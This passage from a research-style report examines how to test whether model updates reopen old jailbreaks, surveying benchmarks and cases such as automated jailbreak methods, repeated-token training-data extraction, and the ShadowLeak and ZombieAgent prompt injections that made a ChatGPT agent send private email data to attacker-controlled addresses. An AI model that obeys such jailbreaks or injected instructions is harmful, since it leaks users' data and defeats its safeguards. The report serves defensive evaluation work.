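The developer should then run the attack on the versions from just before and just after the patch. It belongs in the suite as a patched attack only if it worked before the patch and failed after it. Otherwise, a later success might expose a flaw that the patch never fixed.

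The developer has to keep the last safe version working, with its weights, prompt and filters, to run it beside each new one. Outsiders often can't do this. When Ma, Yang and Kästner wrote their paper, OpenAI had already scheduled four of the five models in it for withdrawal in 2024. Once a company withdraws a model that it never released for download, outsiders can test only its successors, which is one reason public reports often lack results for the older model.

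The judge's version should also stay fixed. If the developer replaces the judge, the new one should rescore the stored answers. Otherwise, a stricter judge could make an unchanged model look worse.

Two kinds of harmless prompt complete the suite. The first is ordinary requests that resemble harmful ones, which reveal over-refusal. The second is harmless requests in the same disguise as an attack. Maple and colleagues point out that a model may respond safely to an encoded request only because it can't decode it. A more capable successor may decode the request and comply, which looks like a lost defence. If the old version also failed to answer a harmless question in the same code, it probably never had a defence against that attack.

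### Held-out attacks and adaptive re-tests

Attacks that the developer replays in training become less useful as tests, because the model may have learned only their wording. The developer therefore has to keep some attacks out of training.

Suppose the suite has 200 attacks in 20 families of ten. The developer could leave four families out of training entirely, then train on eight attacks from each of the other 16 and hold out the remaining two. This gives three groups:

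| Group | Attacks | What a rise in success would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Used in training | 128 | The model has lost a defence it practised |
| Held out from the same families | 32 | The defence has narrowed to the trained wordings |
| Held-out families | 40 | General resistance has weakened |

Developers usually add the attack that prompted a training patch to the training data, so the held-out attacks in its family have to be rewordings. The developer should confirm that each rewording worked before the patch and stopped working because of it. If a held-out attack later works again and the developer trains against it, it joins the attacks used in training, and the suite needs a new held-out attack to replace it.

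The stored attacks can also serve as starting points for adaptive re-tests of the old and new versions. The developer should repeat each re-test several times, because automated attacks also involve randomness.

### How many tries each attack needs

Suppose a patched model refuses an attack 20 times in a row. If the attack's true success rate is p and the tries are independent, the chance of this is (1 − p)²⁰. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. For n refusals in a row,

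upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With 20 refusals the limit is about 14%, so the result is still compatible with an attack that works about one time in seven.

| Refusals in a row | Highest success rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Beyond about 30 tries, the limit is close to 3 divided by the number of tries, so making it ten times smaller takes about ten times as many tries.

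A large suite also produces false regressions. Suppose 1,000 attacks each succeed 1% of the time on both the old version and the new one, and each is tried ten times per version. The chance that an attack fails all ten times on the old version is 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%, and the chance that it succeeds at least once on the new version is 9.6%. The chance of both is 8.6%, so about 86 attacks will look like regressions even though their success rates haven't changed.

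About 86 others will appear fixed, for the same reason. The developer can use this symmetry to test whether an update weakened any defences. Suppose the developer instead finds 130 apparent regressions and 86 apparent fixes. If the update had no effect, each of these 216 changes would be equally likely to be a regression or a fix, so the developer should expect about 108 regressions, with a standard deviation of about 7. A count of 130 is three standard deviations above that, which is good evidence that some defences weakened. Statisticians call this paired comparison McNemar's test.

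Many attacks in a suite share a template and tend to succeed or fail together, so the true standard deviation may be well above 7. The totals also show only a net loss, so they could be equal even if an update broke 50 defences and repaired 50 others.

To find out which attacks have changed, the developer can test in two stages. In the example with 1,000 unchanged attacks, about 96 succeed at least once on the new version. The developer reruns only those, with 100 new tries on each version. An unchanged attack will succeed about once on each version, while one whose success rate has risen to 30% will succeed about 30 times on the new version. The second stage needs new tries because the first also selects attacks that succeeded by chance.

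The two stages take about 39,000 runs, compared with 200,000 for trying every attack 100 times on both versions. The first stage would have a 97% chance of detecting an attack that succeeds 30% of the time, but it is much worse at finding small changes. An attack whose success rate has risen from 1% to 5% has a 60% chance of failing all ten tries and so not being tested in the second stage.

Pooling related attacks makes small changes easier to detect. Fifty attacks from one family, with ten tries each, give 500 tries per version. A rise from 1% to 5% across the family would increase the expected number of successes from 5 to 25. Ma, Yang and Kästner recommend grouping cases for testing in general, with a threshold for each meaningful group. They argue that single cases change too often to serve as tests and that an overall average is too coarse. For a safety suite, attack families are the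 obvious groups, though a serious attack may still deserve its own threshold.

### Predicting which cases will flip

Testing would take less work if a developer could predict which attacks an update was likely to reopen. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, from August 2026, looked for warning signs of regression on ordinary tasks. Its main tests covered five updates of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using multiple-choice questions, maths problems and programming tasks.

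Some of the signals measured how sure a single model was of its answer. Others measured how far the update had moved the model's probabilities or internal activations. The researchers tested whether adding each signal improved a simple predictor of negative flips that already used the new model's confidence.

The best signal varied by task and by update. Confidence was strongest on multiple-choice questions and easier maths, while changes in the probabilities helped more often on harder maths and code. Combining several signals rarely beat the best single one. The flips were not simply the cases the old model had found hard.

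The older GPT-3.5 study also suggests that a model's confidence is an unreliable warning of regressions. Ma, Yang and Kästner ran the same inputs 20 times and found that 63.8% of the regressions came on inputs where the model gave the same label every time. Neither study tested jailbreaks, so a useful signal for attacks may still exist. It might not reduce testing much, though, because most of the signals require running the new model on every case. A developer could use them to decide which attacks to try more times, but not which to leave out.

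### Public benchmarks

MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, published version 1.0 of its jailbreak benchmark in October 2026. The benchmark has 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of 11 categories such as violent crime and privacy. Maple and colleagues sent each request to eight open-weight models (models that anyone can download), first in plain form and then inside twelve known types of jailbreak. They excluded one type from the results because the judge could not assess it properly.

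The main measure is the Resilience Gap, the share of safe responses to plain requests minus the share of safe responses under attack. Across all eight models, unsafe responses rose from 11.08% on plain requests to 18.65% under attack, a gap of 7.57 percentage points.

This gap compares a model under attack with the same model on plain requests, not with its predecessor, so it can be misleading as a test for regressions. Suppose an update raises a model's rate of unsafe responses to plain requests from 5% to 10%, while the rate under attack stays at 20%. The gap shrinks from 15 points to 10, which makes the model look more resilient even though it has become less safe. To find regressions, a developer would have to compare the rates under attack across versions.

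The gap for text models was 19.8 points in version 0.5 of the benchmark, but Maple and colleagues warn that the lower figure in version 1.0 does not show that models have become safer. The models, requests, attacks and judge all changed between the two versions. Developers face the same problem whenever they add attacks to a private suite, and they can address it by also running the old version of the model on the new suite.

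MLCommons does not publish its attack prompts, templates or code, to avoid helping attackers and to stop developers from training their models on the test. Authorised auditors can see the full records. The public results give each model's overall gap but not its results for each type of attack, so outsiders can't use them to count negative flips.

JailbreakBench, an older public benchmark, takes the opposite approach. According to Maple and colleagues, it stores a fixed set of harmful behaviours, the attack prompts, standard assumptions about what an attacker can do, and shared settings for running and judging the tests. Anyone who submits an attack must publish it.

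Publishing the attacks suits regression testing, because anyone can run the same text on two versions of a model and check someone else's result. But developers can also train on the published texts, so a perfect score may show only that a model has learned them. A private suite avoids this problem, but outsiders must then rely on the developer's account of the results. A developer could use both, running the public attacks so that others can repeat the check and the private ones to test whether the defence extends beyond the public set.

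### What developers report about old attacks

OpenAI has re-run stored attacks on GPT-5.6, and Anthropic has done the same on its filters. Both published only totals or averages from these tests.

A total of zero successes, like the one for GPT-5.6, is the easiest result to interpret because it means no attack in the set got through during the test, though the number of tries still matters. If the total is higher, readers need to know how many attacks the old version blocked and the new one let through, how many tries each attack got, and how often the judge was wrong. A developer could publish these figures without revealing the text of any attack.

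## What deployed models and public reports show

Developers publish little beyond totals and averages, so most detailed evidence about how deployed models handle old attacks comes from outsiders. A few research groups have run the same attack methods on successive releases, and in some of these tests newer models were clearly less resistant than earlier ones. Security firms and journalists often report that an old jailbreak works on a new model, but most of these reports describe flaws that nobody had fixed or new ways around a fix.

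### Ten OpenAI versions under the same attacks

*Robustness Over Time* (Liu, Cong and colleagues, 2023) tested three automated jailbreak methods on ten versions of OpenAI's models. GPTFuzz makes random changes to human-written jailbreak templates. PAIR has a second language model revise the prompt, and TAP adds a third model to discard unpromising drafts. The researchers used these methods to seek answers to 160 questions that break AI companies' usage policies. They have since extended the study to models from 2024 and 2025.

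The table gives the percentage of questions on which each version resisted, first in plain form and then under each attack.

| Version | Plain | GPTFuzz | PAIR | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 71.3 | 14.4 | 25.0 | 28.7 |
| GPT-3.5, November 2023 | 100.0 | 56.2 | 36.3 | 38.7 |
| GPT-3.5, January 2024 | 97.5 | 25.0 | 23.1 | 28.7 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 53.7 | 20.6 | 50.0 | 62.5 |
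| GPT-4, November 2023 | 91.2 | 33.8 | 55.0 | 69.4 |
| GPT-4, January 2024 | 85.0 | 53.7 | 68.1 | 78.7 |
| GPT-4, April 2024 | 69.4 | 13.7 | 63.4 | 71.9 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 53.7 | 21.9 | 10.6 | 21.3 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 68.1 | 45.6 | 21.9 | 27.5 |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 | 71.9 | 55.0 | 22.5 | 35.0 |

GPT-3.5 became much more resistant in November 2023 and lost most of that gain two months later. Its score against GPTFuzz fell from 56.2% to 25.0%, so at least 50 of the 160 questions were negative flips. GPT-4 had at least 64 negative flips against GPTFuzz between January and April 2024.

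The largest drop came when OpenAI replaced GPT-4 with GPT-4o, a newly trained model. Resistance to PAIR fell from 63.4% to 10.6%, and resistance to TAP from 71.9% to 21.3%. Liu and colleagues treat GPT-4o as a separate family and don't discuss this comparison, but a company that followed OpenAI's releases would have made that switch. GPT-4o improved with each later version, but by November 2024 it still resisted PAIR only about a third as often as the April version of GPT-4 had.

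These are adaptive re-tests, because PAIR and TAP generate new prompts for every target. They can show that a version became weaker against a method, but not whether any particular jailbreak prompt became more or less effective. They also can't show why a version became weaker, since OpenAI doesn't publish what it changed between versions.

A useless answer can also count as resistance in these scores, because a judge model decides whether each answer contains the forbidden content. The first Llama models, which Meta released without any refusal training, scored close to 100% on the plain questions. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored higher against TAP than on the same questions in plain form, which makes little sense if the score measures only refusals.

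The November version of GPT-3.5 was unusually bad at following instructions. It scored 18.9% on a simple test of judging whether film reviews are positive, compared with 87.4% for the version before it and 74.2% for the one after. Some jailbreaks may have failed because the model couldn't follow their elaborate instructions. If so, part of the January loss in resistance to jailbreaks was a side effect of repairing the model's ability to follow instructions.

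Liu and colleagues suspect instead that new safety systems made the November version stricter and worse at other tasks. They cite an OpenAI announcement, but it introduced custom chatbots that users build on ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence about the model itself.

The drop in GPT-4's resistance to attacks between January and April 2024 is harder to dismiss. The April version also answered more of the plain questions, which suggests that OpenAI had made it more willing to comply in general. But its resistance to GPTFuzz fell by 40 percentage points, compared with only 5 for PAIR and 7 for TAP. A general increase in willingness alone would probably have lowered resistance to the three attacks more evenly.

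Liu and colleagues also tested a change they controlled, by training Qwen2 7B, an open model, on about 20,000 safety examples. This one round of training raised the model's resistance to all three attacks, from 13.7% to 43.8% against GPTFuzz, from 16.9% to 86.3% against PAIR and from 15.6% to 90.6% against TAP. But its score on the film review test fell from 83.8% to 52.2%. A developer who saw that drop might well loosen the model again in the next release.

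### How the starting version changes the result

Some of the same researchers tested the default versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every two weeks in early 2024 (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2024, *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*). Developers get the default version if they don't ask for a specific one. On 16 February, OpenAI moved the GPT-3.5 default from the June 2023 version to the January 2024 one. Every attack except PAIR then became less successful. Jailbreaks written by people lost most of their effect, as did most of those that encode or translate the request. GPTFuzz, PAIR and TAP changed less.

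The January version appears as an improvement in one study and a decline in the other because the default skipped the November version. Compared with the June version, the January version resisted GPTFuzz more often, TAP equally often and PAIR slightly less often. A company that used the default would have noticed an improvement or no change, while one that had chosen the November version by name and then upgraded would have lost resistance to all three attacks.

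The GPT-4 default stayed on the June 2023 version throughout, and attack success hardly changed. Success rates for both models fluctuated slightly even while the version stayed the same. Chu and colleagues suspect unannounced updates, but they sampled only one answer per prompt in each round, so chance could also explain small changes.

### Attacks that older models could not read

Chu and colleagues also tested 17 jailbreak methods on three generations of Meta's small Llama chat models. Fifteen of the 17 worked less often on Llama 3.1 than on Llama 2. The table gives attack success rates in per cent for six of the methods and the average for all 17.

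| Method | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIM, a role-play jailbreak | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| GPTFuzz | 41 | 31 | 25 |
| LAA, a template with an optimised ending | 88 | 88 | 55 |
| TAP | 44 | 47 | 43 |
| Translation into Zulu | 8 | 14 | 21 |
| Encoding combined with other tricks | 6 | 15 | 21 |
| Average of all 17 | 36 | 29 | 26 |

The success rates of the last two methods more than doubled from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, although the average fell. Llama 2 usually withstood both methods, but possibly only because it couldn't understand Zulu or decode the text. Both worked about three-quarters of the time on GPT-4, which Chu and colleagues attribute to GPT-4's greater ability to process such text. If the same is true of Llama, the newer models became capable enough to expose a weakness that Meta had never patched, rather than losing an earlier protection.

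The results for well-known role-play jailbreaks are more encouraging. Three that were popular on a public website succeeded 13% to 20% of the time on Llama 2, at most 2% of the time on Llama 3, and never on Llama 3.1. Whatever Meta did to block them in Llama 3 still worked in the next release.

The two studies got opposite results for GPTFuzz, even though they share researchers and a question set. Chu and colleagues found that Llama 3 resisted it better than Llama 2, whereas Liu and colleagues found the reverse for the same pair of small chat models. The first study used each model's most likely answer and the second sampled answers partly at random, which may explain the difference. A modest change in an average between two versions is weak evidence of a regression if the direction of the change depends on a sampling setting.

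### Weaknesses that return in generated code

A larger study of a related problem shows how much an average can hide. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) tested whether newer models write safer code. The researchers gave the models ordinary programming tasks, without attacking the models themselves, and then ran the finished programs on malicious input. They tested 32 models from seven families, including those of OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, with three successive releases per family. Each model wrote 100 programs for each of 119 tasks.

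In every model family, the newest release produced more programs that both worked and passed the security tests than the first release. But the newest models from OpenAI and Google did worse on some memory and integer errors that their predecessors had handled. Santos de Moura and colleagues recommend that developers compare each new version with the previous one separately for every type of weakness.

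GPT-3.5's scores against GPTFuzz are also a reason to study more than two versions per family. The model gained resistance between the June and November versions, then lost most of it by the January version. Comparing only June and January would suggest modest progress (14.4% to 25.0%), while comparing only November and January would suggest a steep decline.

An earlier study of the same kind, by Cannavale and colleagues, followed four versions each of GPT, Claude Sonnet and Llama but drew only ten programs per task, too few to detect rare weaknesses reliably. It also found no progress in Llama, its only open-weight family. All five open-weight families in the larger study improved, so Llama's record was a poor guide to the others.

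### Old jailbreaks on new models

Public reports usually concern a single attack on a single version. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, several security firms tried known jailbreaks on it. According to SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT, DeepSeek Vulnerable to AI Jailbreaks*, the firm Kela found that two role-play jailbreaks that OpenAI had already patched in ChatGPT worked on R1. Kela then found that similar jailbreaks worked on Alibaba's new model, Qwen 2.5-VL. Fortune (2025) reported that researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 common jailbreak prompts on R1 and that it failed every test.

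These cases drew public attention back to old attacks, but no patch failed. OpenAI's fix protected ChatGPT, and nothing in the reports suggests that DeepSeek or Alibaba had ever blocked the same attacks.

In a more recent case, FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro soon after its release in April 2026. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model refused every harmful request when asked plainly. But it complied every time when the team took a jailbreak written for its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, from social media and used it unchanged, which took about 15 minutes of effort. Two jailbreaks that the team developed itself, in 45 and 150 minutes, each succeeded 99.6% of the time.

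Struppek and colleagues conclude that DeepSeek never patched the flaw, which is the most natural reading. The attack worked on V3.2 when its author published it, and it worked unchanged on the next major version about five months after V3.2 came out. There is no sign that DeepSeek blocked it in between.

Some flaws affect many companies at once. *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) is a notice from the CERT Coordination Center, a US organisation that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws. The first jailbreak places a fictional scenario inside another, and the second starts by asking the model how it should not reply. The first worked on services from eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with almost the same wording each time. The second worked on seven of them.

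According to the notice, various affected companies supplied statements and changed their services to prevent the attacks. But it includes a statement from only one, DeepSeek, and lists the status of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and X as unknown. One part of the notice lists DeepSeek as unaffected by the first jailbreak, and another lists it as affected. The notice also doesn't name model versions. Someone who got one of these jailbreaks to work today could not tell from the notice whether the company had ever blocked the attack.

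### New routes around a fix

In two of the best-documented cases where an attack seemed to return, the later attack was a variant of the original. The first case began in 2023, when a team mostly from Google DeepMind found that asking ChatGPT to repeat certain words forever could make it print text it had memorised during training. 404 Media's *Google Researchers' Attack Prompts ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data* reports that this text included large amounts of information identifying private individuals.

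OpenAI responded with a filter on the input. Dropbox's *Bye Bye Bye*, published in March 2024, reports that ChatGPT models had begun to reject prompts that repeated a single token many times. Dropbox's researchers found that repeating a sequence of several tokens could still set off the same behaviour in GPT-3.5, and they extracted memorised training data from both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The filter worked as designed, but its design followed the published attack too closely and had never covered these longer sequences.

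Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, also tested a range of AI products and found that the original repeated-token attack still worked on one but failed on most. That product may never have had a defence against it, but only a test of its earlier versions could confirm this.

The second case is ShadowLeak, a prompt injection attack that researchers at the security company Radware discovered. It targeted the ChatGPT agent that does research for users. An attacker hid instructions in an email, for example as white text on a white background. When the agent read the inbox, it added private data to a web address that the attacker controlled and opened it, which sent the attacker the data. SecurityBrief Asia reports that Radware told OpenAI about the flaw on 18 June 2025 and that OpenAI confirmed a fix in early September.

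The fix stopped ChatGPT from altering web addresses, so it could open them only exactly as given. Zvika Babo of Radware soon found a way around it. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* explains that the new attack supplies a ready-made address for each letter and digit, then has ChatGPT open them in the order that spells out the data. Because ChatGPT never altered an address, the fix didn't block the attack. Babo reported it in September 2025, OpenAI fixed it in mid-December, and Radware published the details in January 2026 as *ZombieAgent*.

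The new attack is a variant because it would almost certainly have worked before the first fix, when ChatGPT was free to open ready-made addresses. OpenAI's first patch closed one way of sending data out but left the underlying problem, that the agent follows instructions in an email. Until developers fix that, any remaining way to send data out could allow another variant.

### An attack that reporters could not repeat

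In October 2024, Marco Figueroa, who manages an AI bug bounty programme at Mozilla, published two ways to disguise a request to GPT-4o. The first was to write the request in hexadecimal, a number code that computers use, and the second was to replace some of its words with emojis. According to SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Jailbreak*, the model refused to write code exploiting a known software flaw when asked plainly, but wrote it when the request was in hexadecimal.

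SecurityWeek's reporters could not get either method to work, which they took as a sign that OpenAI had patched the flaws. They may well be right, since bug bounty programmes exist to get flaws fixed. But the article doesn't give the number of attempts, so chance could also explain the failures.

### Two generations without a universal jailbreak

Some newer evidence suggests that improvements can last. In July 2026, FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* tested four leading models on five areas of threat (chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive and cyber). The team collected 67 jailbreak techniques, such as role-play, false authority and encoding, mostly from public sources. They tested 1,000 random combinations of these techniques and another 500 that experts put together. A combination counted as universal if it succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one area.

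| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random | Universal jailbreaks, expert | Cost to find one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |

The testers also found no universal jailbreaks in the previous models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so two generations in a row withstood the same kinds of well-known attack. This fits OpenAI's tests with GPT-Red, in which later models tended to be safer.

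However, because both versions scored zero, the test could easily have missed a smaller loss. An attack whose success rate rose from 5% to 60% would not have counted as universal on either version. The sample is also small compared with the number of possible attacks. After 1,000 failures, up to 0.3% of random combinations could still be universal jailbreaks. The techniques allow more than 100 million combinations, so as many as 300,000 could work.

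The test also left out attackers that adapt to the model's replies, such as UK AISI's testers, who kept finding universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. The leaderboard is good evidence that the two companies have kept common attacks blocked, but it doesn't measure what a determined attacker can do.

Grok is the only model on the leaderboard whose score changed enough between versions to suggest regressions. Random search found more universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 than on Grok 4.3, despite the improvement in biology. These are totals, so some jailbreaks that worked on Grok 4.5 may have failed on Grok 4.3 or fallen just short of the 75% success threshold. FAR.AI could settle this by listing which combinations passed the threshold on each version, without publishing their text.

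FAR.AI also rewrote most of the public jailbreaks before testing them, because it expects developers to patch their models against widely shared texts. Unit 42 found that "do anything now", an early role-play jailbreak, had become less effective. Both suggest that patches against well-known jailbreaks usually keep working, though rewritten versions may still succeed.

### Why outsiders can seldom identify a regression

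None of the public reports described here demonstrates a true regression.

| Report | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Known jailbreaks on DeepSeek R1 | Never fixed | No sign that DeepSeek had blocked them |
| Known jailbreaks on Qwen 2.5-VL | Never fixed | No sign that Alibaba had blocked them |
| V3.2 jailbreak on DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Never fixed | Worked unchanged on both versions |
| Two jailbreaks across many companies | Never fixed when reported | Later status mostly unknown |
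| Repeated tokens in one AI product | Probably never fixed | No test of an earlier version |
| Repeated sequences in ChatGPT | Variant | Filter covered only single tokens |
| ZombieAgent | Variant | Fix covered only altered addresses |
| Encoded requests to GPT-4o | Not reproducible | Unknown number of attempts |

Eight prominent cases can't establish how rare regressions are. Finding no regressions among eight randomly chosen reports would still be compatible with regressions making up 31% of all such reports. These eight are also a biased sample, because researchers and journalists prefer attacks that are new or that affect many users.

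The strongest evidence of regressions in deployed models is therefore statistical. GPT-3.5 in January 2024, GPT-4 in April 2024, and GPT-4o when it replaced GPT-4 each resisted an attack method less often than their predecessor had. Those drops are too large to be chance, although the scoring problems leave their true size uncertain. Nobody has shown that a safety patch caused any of them.

Outsiders can rarely show that a fix reopened an old attack, because people publish jailbreaks that work and seldom record the ones that fail. When an old attack succeeds, there is usually no dated proof that the previous version blocked it. Companies also change their services without notice. Dropbox learned of OpenAI's filter on repeated tokens by running into it, and developers using the default GPT-3.5 in February 2024 got a different model under the same name.

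Open-weight models are the exception because outsiders can compare old versions with new ones. Struppek and colleagues warn that a developer can't patch a model once people have downloaded it, so its flaws remain indefinitely. But because the downloaded copy doesn't change, anyone with enough computing power can run each jailbreak many times on both DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with the same settings and the same judge, and count the ones that work only on the newer model.
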